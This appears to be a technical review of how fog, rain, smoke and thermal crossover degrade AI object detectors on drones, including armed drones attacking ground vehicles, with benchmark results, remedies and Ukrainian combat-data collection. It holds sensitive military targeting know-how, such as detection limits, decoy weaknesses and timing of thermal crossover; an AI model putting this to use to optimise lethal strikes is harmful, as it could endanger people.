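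Rain forms a thinner veil than fog but adds streaks. A large drop falls at about 8 metres per second, so it moves 8 centimetres during an exposure of one hundredth of a second. Two metres from a camera with a focal length of 960 pixels, this makes a streak 38 pixels long but only one or two pixels wide. At 50 metres the streak is shorter than 2 pixels and blends into the veil. Drops on the lens cause problems for longer, because they are too close to be in focus and each one blurs a patch of the image until it moves. If a drop covers the target, the recogniser will probably miss it in the next few frames too.

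Falling snow adds bright specks to the image, and settled snow changes how the ground and the target look. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) compares several detectors on real drone images. In its example with snow and fog, every detector missed the buses because the snow on them made them look different from those in the training images. Clearer air would not have removed this cause, but a single scene cannot show how often it occurs.

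Dust and smoke come in patches, so their effect depends on how much lies along the line of sight. If smoke removes light at a rate of 0.2 per metre, a cloud 20 metres deep lets through exp(−4), or 1.8 per cent, of the light, about as much as 1 kilometre of fog when visibility is 1 kilometre. In a wind of 5 metres per second, the cloud takes four seconds to drift across a fixed line of sight, and a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 120 metres in that time. The target can therefore vanish and reappear during a single approach. Black smoke from burning fuel mostly absorbs light, so it darkens the scene instead of whitening it. Thermal cameras can see through some kinds of smoke, but not all.

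Public tests in smoke are scarce. In *HazyDet*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found only one dataset besides their own for detecting objects from drones in haze. That dataset, A2I2, has 359 images and uses artificial smoke. Results from fog do not carry over to battlefield smoke, which has sharp edges and changes from second to second.

### Tests with simulated weather

Testers usually add simulated weather to existing images. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019, cited in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, 2021) established this approach for detectors by adding noise, blur, snow, frost and fog at several strengths. The objects do not move, so the hand-drawn boxes around them remain valid and any change in the detector's score comes from the added effect.

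*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, October 2026) used this approach to measure how a detector's performance falls as fog thickens. The cameras were on the ground, pointed up at drones, so the figures do not transfer directly to a drone looking down at vehicles. The researchers added fog at ten strengths to daylight-camera video from 91 test sequences. They trained one YOLOv5m detector on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy images, and repeated each training run three times.

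The fog strength setting, β, plays the role of σ. The video has no distance measurements, so a formula replaces distance and makes the fog thickest in the middle of the frame, where most of the drones are. For a frame 1,920 pixels wide, the formula gives the remaining contrast in the second column below. The scores are mAP@0.5:0.95, in per cent.

| Fog strength β | Contrast left at frame centre | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
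|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 100% | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 37.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.07 | 5% | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| 0.10 | 1.3% | 6.6 | 36.5 |
| 0.12 | 0.5% | 3.8 | 24.3 |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 2.2 | 9.3 |

The detector trained on clear images lost 96 per cent of its score between clear air and the thickest fog. Levy Birkental and colleagues stress that most of this loss came in fog they call light to moderate. However, their lightest fog already removes nearly 90 per cent of the contrast at the centre of the frame, the loss expected at 500 metres when visibility is about 900 metres, so the test does not cover thinner fog and haze. A control test with even fog across the frame covers part of that range. The detector scored 49.2 per cent with about 36 per cent of the contrast left, and 11.4 per cent with 6 per cent left. It therefore still worked after losing almost two thirds of the contrast, but failed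 at some point before the loss reached 94 per cent.

The failures were mostly missed drones. At β = 0.07, recall had fallen from 92 to 38 per cent, but the remaining boxes fitted the drones about as well as before. Fog did not hurt small targets most, although the researchers had expected it to. They consider this result inconclusive because they trained the detector on images shrunk to 640 pixels and cannot fully separate the effect of fog on small targets from that of low resolution.

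Rain reduced accuracy less than fog did in a comparable test. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Munir and colleagues in which torrential rain cut the same type of detector's mAP@0.5 from 95.6 per cent to 47.9 per cent. Heavy motion blur cut it to 21.9 per cent, and the thickest fog in the newer study cut it to 4.8 per cent.

Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, also found that fog mainly causes missed targets. Their targets were also drones, and they used a neural network to estimate relative distances in each image. In their tracking tests, a score of 1 means the software followed every drone without error. On one video, the smallest detector trained on clear images scored 1.00 in clear air, 0.27 in fog that left 20 per cent of the contrast at the farthest points, and zero in fog that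 left 3 per cent. The tracker could not make up for the missed detections.

A drone seen against an empty sky looks small and isolated, so even in fog there is little that a detector could mistake for it. The view down from a drone is more cluttered. In the real drone images in *Teaching in adverse scenes*, dense fog blurred the targets until detectors confused them with background structures, which also caused false detections.

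### Real fog and the limits of simulation

Feng and colleagues tested 20 detectors on cars, trucks and buses seen from drones. Their HazyDet dataset contains 11,000 images with simulated haze and 600 photographs taken in real fog over cities, countryside and coast. All 20 detectors scored lower on the real fog than on the simulated haze. The best, their own DeCoDet, reached a strict mAP of 52.0 per cent on simulated haze and 38.7 on real fog. Its score fell from 60.5 to 55.0 for cars, from 34.0 to 21.9 for trucks and from 61.9 to 39.2 for buses. The truck and bus figures are much less certain, because the real test images contain 5,222 cars but only 142 trucks and 179 buses. The real images also show different places from the simulated ones, which could account for part of the gap.

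Tests on simulated haze were better at predicting how detectors would rank on real fog than how they would score, and simulated images were a poor substitute for real ones in training. VFNet, a standard detector, scored 49.5 per cent on simulated haze after training on it, but only 25.6 per cent on real fog. Further training on just 400 real foggy images raised its real-fog score to 35.6 per cent.

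In Mohamed and Huang's tests, adding simulated fog to training images did not by itself improve detection in real fog. They trained detectors on 270,000 driving images, either clear or with fog added, and tested them on 1,140 real foggy road images from another dataset. The detector trained on clear images scored 6.5 per cent, compared with 6.3 for one trained with visibility fixed at 150 metres and 5.9 for one trained with visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. The fixed-visibility detector had scored 31.9 per cent on simulated fog. Much of the drop on real fog reflects the change of dataset, since the detector trained on clear images did just as badly. People judged the new simulated fog more realistic than an older method's in 93 per cent of comparisons, but it gave detectors no measurable advantage.

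The strength settings in these simulations also cannot be compared directly, because each group measured distance in its own way. Pouladi and colleagues used β from 0.4 to 3.6, and Levy Birkental and colleagues used 0.05 to 0.14. Neither scale can be converted into kilometres of visibility without an assumption about distance, so a pilot cannot use a result such as "works up to β = 0.1" as a weather limit.

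Tests in real weather are hard to interpret because other conditions change too. Van Lier and colleagues at TNO filmed people, vehicles and animals from fixed cameras 30 metres up, in good weather, wind, rain of about 5 millimetres an hour and haze. The objects averaged only 12 to 19 pixels across. An ordinary YOLOv8 detector, which analyses one frame at a time, scored an average precision of 56 per cent in good weather, 41 in wind, 67 in rain and 59 in haze. However, the objects in the rain videos were larger and the good-weather set included other scenes, and the researchers concluded that they could not tie the detector's results to the weather.

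A version that takes three frames, one second apart, scored between 74 and 81 per cent in every condition. It could distinguish moving objects from swaying grass and falling rain without any training on bad weather. The scoring was lenient, since an IoU of 0.25 was enough for a detection to count as correct, and the cameras were fixed, which avoided the alignment problems that a moving drone has.

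### Removing the haze first

One remedy is to clean the image before detection. If the software can estimate t and A, it can solve the fog formula for the clear image:

J = (I − A·(1 − t)) ÷ t

Dividing by t restores the contrast but magnifies the camera's noise by the same factor. When 14 per cent of the contrast is left (t = 0.14), both grow about sevenfold, so the target stands out from the noise no better than before. The division helps by making the image look more like the clear images the detector was trained on. The result also depends on the value of t, which the software has to estimate from a single image.

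Feng and colleagues tested nine methods of removing haze from images before passing them to a detector trained only on clear drone images. Without dehazing, the detector scored 39.5 per cent on simulated haze and 21.5 on real fog. Dehazing changed the simulated-haze score by between −0.6 and +5.3 points and the real-fog score by between −1.9 and +2.7, with three of the nine methods lowering the real-fog score. The dark channel prior, which estimates haze from the darkest colour values in each part of an image, gained 4.5 points on simulated haze but lost 0.9 on real fog. The method that helped detection most was among the worst at reproducing the original clear image, so a method's image quality is a poor guide to how much it improves detection. The same detector scored 48.7 and 33.4 after training on simulated haze and then on real fog, higher than with any dehazing method.

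Dehazing can restore the performance of a detector that was not trained on foggy images. In the video where the tracking score of Pouladi and colleagues' smallest detector fell to 0.27, dehazing raised it back to 0.99. For detectors that had been trained on foggy images, dehazing helped less or did harm. In the thickest fog, a medium-sized detector whose training images were half foggy scored 0.58 on the foggy video and 0.11 on the dehazed one.

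### Training on bad weather, and its price

The most reliable remedy in these tests is to include bad weather in the training images. In the October 2026 study, training on foggy images raised the score by as much as 32 points, at β = 0.09. Failure then came only in thicker fog, but the score still fell to 9.3 per cent at the heaviest setting. The test fog came from the same formula as the training fog, which favours this remedy. On real fog, Mohamed and Huang found no such gain until they added real foggy images to the training. Even then, starting with simulated fog helped only after they raised the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, to ten times its default, and the gain over training on real fog alone was at most 1.2 points. *Beyond Clear Skies* finds that its 55,187 computer-rendered images, with rain, snow and fog across the seasons, work best as an addition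 to general training images. They reduced both missed drones and false alarms on real footage.

The detector trained on foggy images also loses some accuracy in clear weather. In the October 2026 study, it scored 5.2 points lower on clear images, a relative loss of 9.1 per cent. Its recall fell from 91.9 to 89.6 per cent and its precision from 97.1 to 94.6, so the share of its reports that were wrong rose from 2.9 to 5.4 per cent. For an armed drone, the extra false reports may matter more than the small loss in recall. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite a similar loss, 8.2 per cent, for a road-vehicle detector that combined a camera with a laser scanner. They also cite a 2025 study in which dehazing clear images added false detections.

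Training on haze improved TNO's ordinary detector only for objects within a certain size range. In real haze, average precision rose from 59 to 67 per cent for objects of 10 to 15 pixels but fell from 42 to 39 per cent for objects under 10 pixels, which probably had too little detail left for the training to help.

### Adapting in flight

An operator could avoid the loss of performance in clear weather by loading two sets of model weights and switching between them, but a person or the software must decide when to switch. Other methods adjust the image or the model to the conditions.

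Image-adaptive detectors choose filter settings, such as brightness and sharpness, for every frame without new training in flight. One of them, IA-YOLO, scored 38.3 per cent on HazyDet's simulated haze and 22.4 per cent on its real fog. Plain YOLOv3 scored 35.0 and 30.7 per cent, but Feng and colleagues had trained only YOLOv3 further on real fog. The comparison therefore shows the value of real training images more than a weakness of the filters.

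Teacher-student methods, such as the one in *Teaching in adverse scenes*, change the detector itself. One copy of the detector, the teacher, labels new, unlabeled images, and a second copy, the student, trains on the labels with high enough confidence scores. The student can therefore learn only from objects the teacher already detects. If the teacher misses every snow-covered bus, the student learns to treat snow-covered buses as background. The method also needs a stock of images and repeated training passes, so it is better suited to a workshop between missions than to a small attack drone on a flight of several minutes.

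### Detecting that the view is too poor

A detector returns the same empty list for a field hidden by fog as for an empty field. In the October 2026 study, the detector trained on clear images made no confident correct detections once the fog reached about β = 0.09, although the drones were still in the frame. The remaining detections were also wrong more often as the fog thickened.

Rothmeier and Huber found in *Performance Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms Under Adverse Weather Conditions* that detectors show high uncertainty in fog, which could serve as a warning. But a detector reports uncertainty only for the boxes it draws, so there is no warning when it misses an object entirely. Training on fog weakens the signal further. Levy Birkental and colleagues' fog-trained detector still gave many of its correct detections scores near 0.8 at every fog strength, even though it missed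 more drones as the fog thickened.

A separate check could estimate visibility from the image instead. If the drone has its height and camera angle, it can calculate the distance to the ground in each row of the image, assuming flat terrain. Van Lier and colleagues used this geometry to add artificial haze to training images. The same geometry could be used to estimate σ, and hence the visibility, from how quickly the contrast of the ground fades with distance. The software could then ignore empty results beyond a set distance. In the control test with even fog, the detector still worked well at a distance equivalent to about a quarter of the visibility and had almost failed at three quarters. With 1 kilometre of visibility, a cautious limit would be about 250 metres. That limit is based on one detector tested on drones against the sky in simulated fog, so a drone attacking ground vehicles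 would need its own limit from tests in real weather.

An image-quality check on the whole frame would work best in even fog. It could reject a snowfield in perfectly clear air because snow has little contrast, and it could accept a frame in which smoke covers one vehicle because the rest of the frame is sharp.

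## Thermal imaging at night, in smoke and at thermal crossover

A daylight camera records reflected light, so it captures little at night. A thermal camera works in complete darkness because it records infrared radiation, most of which comes from the objects themselves. But a target shows up only if it looks warmer or colder than the ground behind it, and that difference shrinks to zero and reverses over the course of a day.

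### Emitted and reflected heat

All objects give off infrared radiation, and warmer objects give off more. A surface's emissivity, ε, is the amount it gives off as a share of what a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature. Paint, soil, plants, skin and cloth usually have emissivities above 0.9, while polished bare metal can be near 0.1. An opaque surface reflects the remaining share from its surroundings. The camera cannot tell emitted from reflected radiation, so it shows an apparent temperature, roughly

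T_apparent = ε·T + (1 − ε)·T_s

A surface's apparent temperature in a thermal image depends on its true temperature, its emissivity and the apparent temperature of its surroundings, which for a roof means the sky. A clear sky looks very cold in the infrared. If its apparent temperature is −20 °C, a painted roof panel at 30 °C with an emissivity of 0.92 appears to be at 26 °C. A polished panel, also at 30 °C but with an emissivity of 0.1, appears to be at −15 °C and shows up as a cold patch on a warm vehicle.

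Thermal cameras use two bands because the air absorbs much of the radiation between them. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* gives these as roughly 3 to 5 micrometres (mid-wave) and 7 to 14 micrometres (long-wave). By day, a mid-wave image contains substantial reflected sunlight, while a long-wave image shows mostly emitted heat. Mid-wave cameras typically need a cooled detector, which adds weight and cost, so small drones mostly carry long-wave cameras with an uncooled microbolometer, a grid of tiny plates that warm up under radiation and change electrical resistance.

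### What uncooled sensors lose

Thermal cameras have far fewer pixels than daylight cameras. A good thermal camera for a small drone is 640 pixels wide, and cheaper models are 384 or 256. With a 50-degree view, the 640-pixel camera has a focal length of 686 pixels, so the 7-metre vehicle at 500 metres spans under 10 pixels. On a 256-pixel camera with the same view, it spans fewer than 4.

Blur is harder to avoid on a thermal camera than on a daylight camera, because a microbolometer pixel takes around 10 milliseconds to register most of a change in radiation, and no shutter setting can shorten this. If the drone turns at 100 degrees per second, the scene shifts by 12 pixels in that time, which is more than the vehicle's length in the image, and the vehicle leaves a fading trail.

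The camera also closes a shutter from time to time to correct pixel drift, which briefly interrupts the picture. If the interruption lasts half a second, a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres without a new image. Export rules limit some thermal cameras to less than 9 frames per second, so at the same speed the drone travels more than 3 metres between frames.

Processing inside the camera can also make the detector miss targets. The sensor's signal has 12 to 16 bits, but most cameras compress it to 256 grey levels and adjust the mapping from frame to frame, which is called automatic gain control. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* shows a case where the image's contrast shifted abruptly and the detector lost a target that remained visible in the following frames.

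A detector can lose accuracy when it is used with a different make of thermal camera from the one it was trained on. In one dataset, two thermal cameras filmed the same flights at the same time. A detector trained on the higher-resolution camera's images did almost as well on the other camera's images as a detector trained on them (a lenient mAP of 61.4 per cent against 62.5). A detector trained on the lower-resolution images did much worse on the higher-resolution ones, scoring 45.9 per cent against 69.0 for a detector trained on them.

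### A day of heating and cooling

On a clear night, a vehicle parked in a field with its engine off loses heat to the sky through its thin metal panels faster than the soil does, because the soil draws on warmth stored below the surface. By dawn the vehicle is colder than the ground and appears dark on a light background if the camera shows heat as white. After sunrise the metal warms faster than the soil until it reaches thermal crossover, the point at which a target and its background have the same apparent temperature. By noon the vehicle is bright on a darker background. After sunset it again cools faster than the ground, causing a second crossover in the evening.

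The target's polarity, whether it is brighter or darker than its background, reverses twice a day. A detector that has learned vehicles only as bright shapes may miss dark ones. The *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) contains two images of the same place on the North Carolina coast, taken at different times of day, in which land and water swap brightness.

People follow a different pattern because their bodies produce heat. They stand out against cool ground at night, but summer ground can reach the temperature of skin and clothing, and asphalt can exceed it.

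Rain weakens most of these differences. Clouds block the sunlight that heats metal, running water brings surfaces closer to the same temperature, and a film of water gives them all nearly the same emissivity. Contrast returns unevenly as surfaces dry, because evaporation cools the parts that are still wet.

### A worked crossover

Subtracting the ground's apparent temperature from the vehicle's gives the contrast that reaches the camera:

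ΔT = t·[ε_v·(T_v − T_s) − ε_g·(T_g − T_s)]

The subscripts v and g stand for vehicle and ground, and t is the share of infrared radiation that gets through the air. It is the same quantity as in the fog formula, but with a value for this band. Suppose the sky is at −20 °C, the ground stays at 10 °C with an emissivity of 0.97, the vehicle's paint has an emissivity of 0.92, and t is 0.9. The vehicle is at 16 °C at 18:00 and cools by 2 °C an hour.

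| Time | Vehicle's true temperature | Difference from ground | Contrast at the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 16 °C | +6 °C | +3.6 °C |
| 19:00 | 14 °C | +4 °C | +2.0 °C |
| 20:00 | 12 °C | +2 °C | +0.3 °C |
| 21:00 | 10 °C | 0 °C | −1.4 °C |
| 22:00 | 8 °C | −2 °C | −3.0 °C |

The contrast between the vehicle and the ground passes through zero at about 20:11, although the vehicle is still 1.6 °C warmer, because its paint reflects more of the cold sky than the soil does. At 21:00 the two are at the same temperature, but the vehicle looks colder.

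Makers rate a thermal camera's noise by the temperature difference that would produce an equally large signal, typically about 0.05 °C for an uncooled camera. The vehicle's contrast stays below that level for less than four minutes. But the ground is never uniform, and if patches of soil and grass differ in apparent temperature by 1 °C, the vehicle blends in with them for more than an hour, from about 19:38 to 20:44. This clutter therefore affects the length of the crossover far more than sensor noise does, and a more sensitive camera would barely shorten it. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 1,000 papers, also names a low signal-to-clutter ratio as a main reason that small infrared targets are hard to find.

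A real vehicle rarely disappears from a thermal image all at once, because its wheels, tracks, glass and hull cool at different rates. Its outline breaks into parts, which may still defeat a detector that relies on shape. But if the engine is running, an engine deck at 40 °C in the same scene would have a contrast of more than 23 °C.

### Detection when the contrast is low

Among these tests, only *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* reports a detector's errors separately for crossover. The targets in all its tests were small drones, not ground vehicles. Cameras on rotating platforms and on other drones filmed them in long-wave infrared, and each frame was labelled for crossover. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, YOLOv8l missed 37.7 per cent of the drones without crossover and 65.3 per cent of those with it. AP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 86.8 to 64.3 per cent. Crossover affected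 more than half of the labelled drones in this dataset.

The researchers could not fully separate the effect of crossover from that of other features of the scene. The detector missed 12 per cent of the drones against water backgrounds and 68 per cent against urban ones.

*Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) describes a small trial of models on video from a drone 45 metres above a highway in Virginia. At noon, with an air temperature of 13 °C, models that used only thermal images did poorly, probably because of low resolution and warm asphalt, and a model that used only visible images did best. Just after sunset, the asphalt was still warm, but the visible-only models did worst and a thermal-only model found the most oncoming cars.

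*Adapting astronomical source detection software to help detect animals in thermal images* (2017) reports a sharper failure caused by hot roads. The researchers pasted images of cows and people into thermal drone video shot in Britain, and the share their software found dropped to almost zero close to roads. The software was built to find stars, so a modern neural detector might do better, but it would have no more contrast to work with.

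*Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) suggests that morning is the best time to look for people. An automated algorithm found 77, 81 and 100 per cent of them on morning flights, before the ground had warmed up, but there were too few flights for firm conclusions. Haze in some footage was probably condensation on the lens, which can form when a cold camera is exposed to warm, moist air.

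### Smoke, fire and wrecks

Whether a thermal camera can see through smoke depends on the size, material and temperature of the particles. Particles much smaller than the wavelength of the radiation scatter little of it. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a micrometre and long-wave infrared about ten, so smoke particles under a micrometre across can hide a vehicle from a daylight camera while a thermal camera still shows it. Much of the smoke from burning wood and fuel has particles this small, as does screening smoke made from oil droplets. Fog droplets are often around ten micrometres across, so thermal cameras have much less advantage over daylight cameras in dense fog. Coarse dust also blocks both visible light and long-wave infrared.

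Armies also use smokes made to block infrared, which contain flakes or fibres of metal or graphite. Phosphorus smoke absorbs only part of the long-wave band, but when fresh it is also hot enough to glow in the image and hide what is behind it.

The depth of a smoke cloud matters as well as its type. The 20-metre cloud in the earlier example let through 1.8 per cent of visible light. If the smoke removed long-wave radiation at a fifth of the rate it removed visible light, the same cloud would let through 45 per cent of it, but a cloud 100 metres deep would let through only 1.8 per cent. Partial smoke cover also prolongs crossover. If only a tenth of the radiation gets through, the thermal contrast of the vehicle in the worked case stays below the sensor's noise for about 33 minutes instead of four.

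Claims that thermal detectors work in smoke usually rest on the physics of thermal imaging, not on measured detection rates. *Admoab-DETR* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists smoke among the conditions in which thermal sensors can perceive targets, but gives no separate result for smoke.

A fire can reduce contrast across the whole image. Some cameras spread their 256 grey levels evenly between the coldest and hottest points in view. In a scene from 0 to 40 °C, each level covers 0.16 °C. If a fire raises the top to 400 °C, each level covers 1.6 °C, and the vehicle that looked 1.4 °C colder than the ground at 21:00 may appear in the same shade of grey as the ground. Most thermal cameras instead assign levels according to how many pixels have each temperature, so a small fire reduces contrast less.

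Hot objects can also cause false detections. At long range, a stove, a generator and an engine may all appear as bright spots a few pixels wide, too small to tell apart by shape. Decoys with heaters and heat-hiding nets exploit the same weakness. A destroyed vehicle stays warm for hours after burning, then heats and cools with the sun much like an intact one. A detector that labels a wrecked tank "tank" is correct, but an attack on it would be wasted. The main public thermal datasets of ground targets have no class for fires or wrecks, so scores on them cannot show how often detectors mistake either for a target.

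### Scores on infrared benchmarks

The best-known infrared collection of military vehicles comes from the US Army's night-vision directorate and is distributed by the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC). It contains mid-wave video of military vehicles, civilian vehicles and people in a desert, filmed by day and night from 1 to 5 kilometres away. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a modified YOLOv5 on four of the vehicles at 1 to 2.5 kilometres. Tested at the same distances, it scored an mAP of 99.6 per cent at an IoU of 0.5. At 3 kilometres, which was not in its training data, it scored 37.7 per cent, and the unmodified YOLOv5 scored 26.3 per cent.

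A vehicle looks only 17 per cent smaller at 3 kilometres than at 2.5, so the loss of pixels is unlikely to explain most of that drop. The collection has a single one-minute video for each vehicle, distance and time of day, so test frames from the trained distances must come from the same recordings as the training frames. A detector can score highly on them by recognising familiar scenes. The 3-kilometre result is a better guide to performance on a new battlefield. At that distance, the model found 62 per cent of the T-72 tanks, and 70 per cent of its tank reports were right, compared with 28 per cent of its pickup truck reports.

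Time of day affected scores even in familiar scenes. In a separate test at 5 kilometres, the model scored 99.5 per cent at night and 88.3 per cent by day, and an earlier detector showed a similar gap. This split does not isolate the effect of crossover, because "day" and "night" each pool many hours. The scores are also weak evidence about cold, parked vehicles, which fade most easily, because the test vehicles were driving in circles with their engines running. The cameras stood on the ground, which is another way the test differs from an attack drone with a small long-wave camera.

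Drone datasets are closer in viewpoint but contain civilian targets. *HIT-UAV* (Suo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) contains 2,898 long-wave infrared images taken from 60 to 130 metres above Chinese roads, schools and car parks, by day and night but never in rain. YOLOv4 scored an mAP of 84.8 per cent at an IoU of 0.5. It found 91 per cent of the objects, and 14 per cent of its detections were wrong. The researchers attribute the high scores to thermal images having less distracting detail than visible ones.

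The result depended heavily on model size. YOLOv4-tiny, the version suited to a cheap onboard computer, found 214 people, while the full model found 2,370. The smaller model's AP for people was 16.9 per cent, against 89.9 for the full model, though its AP for cars was 83.6. The camera alone cost about 8,000 dollars, far more than many small attack drones. Suo and colleagues note that objects are easier to identify at night, when the ground is cooler, but their published scores combine day and night.

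*Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) introduces DroneVehicle, a dataset of 28,439 pairs of visible and infrared images of urban traffic, about half of them taken at night. The same type of detector scored an mAP of 47.9 per cent on the visible images and 59.2 per cent on the infrared ones. Infrared helped most with cars, raising AP from 68 to 89 per cent, but AP for vans was only 34 per cent. Infrared images lack colour and texture, so rectangular objects can be mistaken for vehicles. They also contain "ghost shadows", vehicle-like marks where there is no vehicle, which the researchers attribute to thermal crossover. The cool patch left on sunlit asphalt after a parked car drives away would look similar.

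Sun and colleagues do not report scores by time of day either. Bouwmans and colleagues find that research on small infrared targets still lacks a single large, realistic dataset that covers the range of real difficulties. Some developers fill gaps in training data by converting visible images into artificial thermal ones, but testing recognition at thermal crossover, in rain or in smoke requires real recordings.

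### Combining visible and thermal images

A fusion detector merges features from a visible and a thermal image of the same scene, usually giving more weight at each point to the image that seems more useful there. Sun and colleagues used fusion to reach a mean average precision (mAP) of 64.0 per cent on the DroneVehicle dataset, about 5 points higher than with infrared alone and 16 higher than with visible images alone. Average precision for cars was slightly lower than with infrared alone.

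Fusing visible and thermal images requires the two to line up. When Li and colleagues corrected the alignment of image pairs in a large test set, all seven fusion detectors they retested improved. Their own detector's strict mAP rose from 31.1 to 36.5 per cent. Misalignment matters most for tiny targets, because a shift of a few pixels can completely separate a target's visible and thermal traces (*LER-YOLO*, 2026). On a moving drone, a likely cause is a difference in timing between the cameras. If they record 20 milliseconds apart while the drone turns at 100 degrees per second, the thermal image shifts by 24 pixels.

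Fusion also makes a detector depend on both cameras. Li and colleagues compared detectors with one image missing on the datasets LLVIP (pedestrians in low light) and M3FD (traffic in varied light and weather). DAMS-DETR and CFT are earlier fusion detectors, and YOLO11m is an ordinary detector that uses one kind of image. The table gives strict mAP in per cent.

| Detector | LLVIP: both | Thermal only | Visible only | M3FD: both | Thermal only | Visible only |
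|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFT | 63.6 | 60.4 | 21.8 | 42.5 | 12.6 | 34.5 |
| DAMS-DETR | 69.6 | 69.3 | 15.0 | 52.9 | 26.9 | 46.6 |
| Admoab-DETR | 71.0 | 70.7 | 57.5 | 55.7 | 43.3 | 52.7 |
| YOLO11m | – | 54.1 | 46.5 | – | 16.3 | 39.0 |

On LLVIP, removing the visible image barely changed DAMS-DETR's score, but removing the thermal image cut it to 15.0 per cent. An ordinary detector using the same visible images scored three times as high, so a drone with a failed thermal camera would do better to switch models. Admoab-DETR, the team's own design, avoids this drop by skipping a missing image instead of processing a blank one, and by training on single images as well as pairs. The design in *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) still reached a lenient mAP of 76.0 per cent on road scenes with one image always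 missing, while a rival fell from 78.7 to 35.0.

The table also shows that fusion adds little when one camera already suits the conditions. Admoab-DETR gained 0.3 points over thermal alone on LLVIP and 3 points over visible alone on M3FD. Its main benefit is that one detector works in both conditions, but it needs about 79 billion operations per pair of images, twelve times as many as YOLOv10n needs for one 640-pixel image. If speed fell in proportion, a Jetson Orin Nano would process fewer than three pairs a second.

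Software can notice a missing image more easily than a degraded one, although mild damage may do little harm. In *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), blurring the visible image lowered the strictest score for detecting drones from 88.0 to 87.0 per cent, and blurring the infrared image lowered it to 82.7. Thermal crossover differs from blur because the picture stays sharp and only the target fades. According to *EGM-Det* (2026), a fusion detector may pass on the unreliable signal when the two images disagree in one part of the scene.

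Sun and colleagues' detector lowers the scores of visible detections according to how dark the image is, but it doesn't lower the scores of thermal detections when thermal contrast is low. In daylight, the visible image may still show a vehicle at crossover. When the evening crossover happens after dark, neither image has much useful information to fuse. This would be true of the 20:11 crossover in the worked case if the sun had already set.

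## Combat video and synthetic images as training data

A detector reliably finds small targets, targets in fog and cold vehicles only if its training images included enough of them. Most public images show civilian life, so developers of military detectors also use combat video, much of it from Ukraine, and synthetic images rendered or generated by software.

### From the front line to the model

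If a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone films a tank under a net, the video travels by radio to the crew and from there to DELTA, the armed forces' battle-management system. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how several analysts can then watch the stream at once through a service called VEZHA, log the tank on a digital map and attach a screenshot. The entry records the vehicle's type and location for anyone who later looks for training images.

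People can label only a small part of the footage. More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, and they collect many terabytes every day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. VEZHA's software ranks live streams by how much is happening and puts reconnaissance over empty fields at the bottom. Within one video, a labeller needs perhaps one frame per second, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

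To label a frame, a person draws a box around each target, such as a tank, and chooses its class. Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry that began as a volunteer group in 2022, spread this work among volunteers and private companies and wrote common rules on resolution, season, metadata and other matters to keep the labels consistent. The team also built models that save analysts time on labelling. But if the model and the analyst both miss a tank under a net, the detector learns from that frame to treat the tank as background. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that good data and labels matter far more than a good model.

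Avengers measures how well models perform on a validation set whose content does not overlap with the training set. For a given tank, the validation set includes images of it in other paint colours, camouflaged, hidden in bushes or covered by an anti-drone net. A drone maker can ask for training images that match its drone's camera, flight altitude and resolution. CSIS reports that small models, each trained for one kind of footage, analyse drone video much more accurately than one large model. They also fit on cheap chips. After training and checks, the developer loads the model onto the drone's computer.

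Ideally, developers then add images of the drone's mistakes to the training data. This is difficult with attack drones because the onboard computer is destroyed on impact, so the only record of the last seconds is the video that reached the crew. Jamming, the main reason for recognising targets on board, also cuts off that video.

Models need continual retraining because the war changes what the cameras record. The Avengers team trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads, where Russian columns were moving in 2022. When those columns withdrew from northern Ukraine, the models became much less useful, and the team had to start again with drone footage, which showed vehicles from other angles and at other sizes. Retraining can be quick if the task is narrow. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect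 enough recordings of a new drone type, and its developers then update every station remotely. Images of ground vehicles take longer to label than sounds because each object needs a box.

### The main collections

OCHI is a non-profit Ukrainian system that shows commanders the video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. Its operators began storing the footage when they realised its value as a record of the war. Hunder (2024), in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, reported that OCHI had collected two million hours of raw video since 2022 from more than 15,000 crews and was adding five or six terabytes a day, according to its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, gives nearly the same numbers for the portal that Ukraine opened to its allies in March 2026. They are probably OCHI's old figures, because at the earlier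 pace the archive would have grown by about a million hours in the meantime.

Avengers Labs, the ministry's platform for training models, has a smaller but labelled dataset of more than five million frames, mostly from DELTA, showing tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. Some headlines, such as Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, mistakenly call the frames videos. Five million frames would make about 46 hours of video at 30 frames per second.

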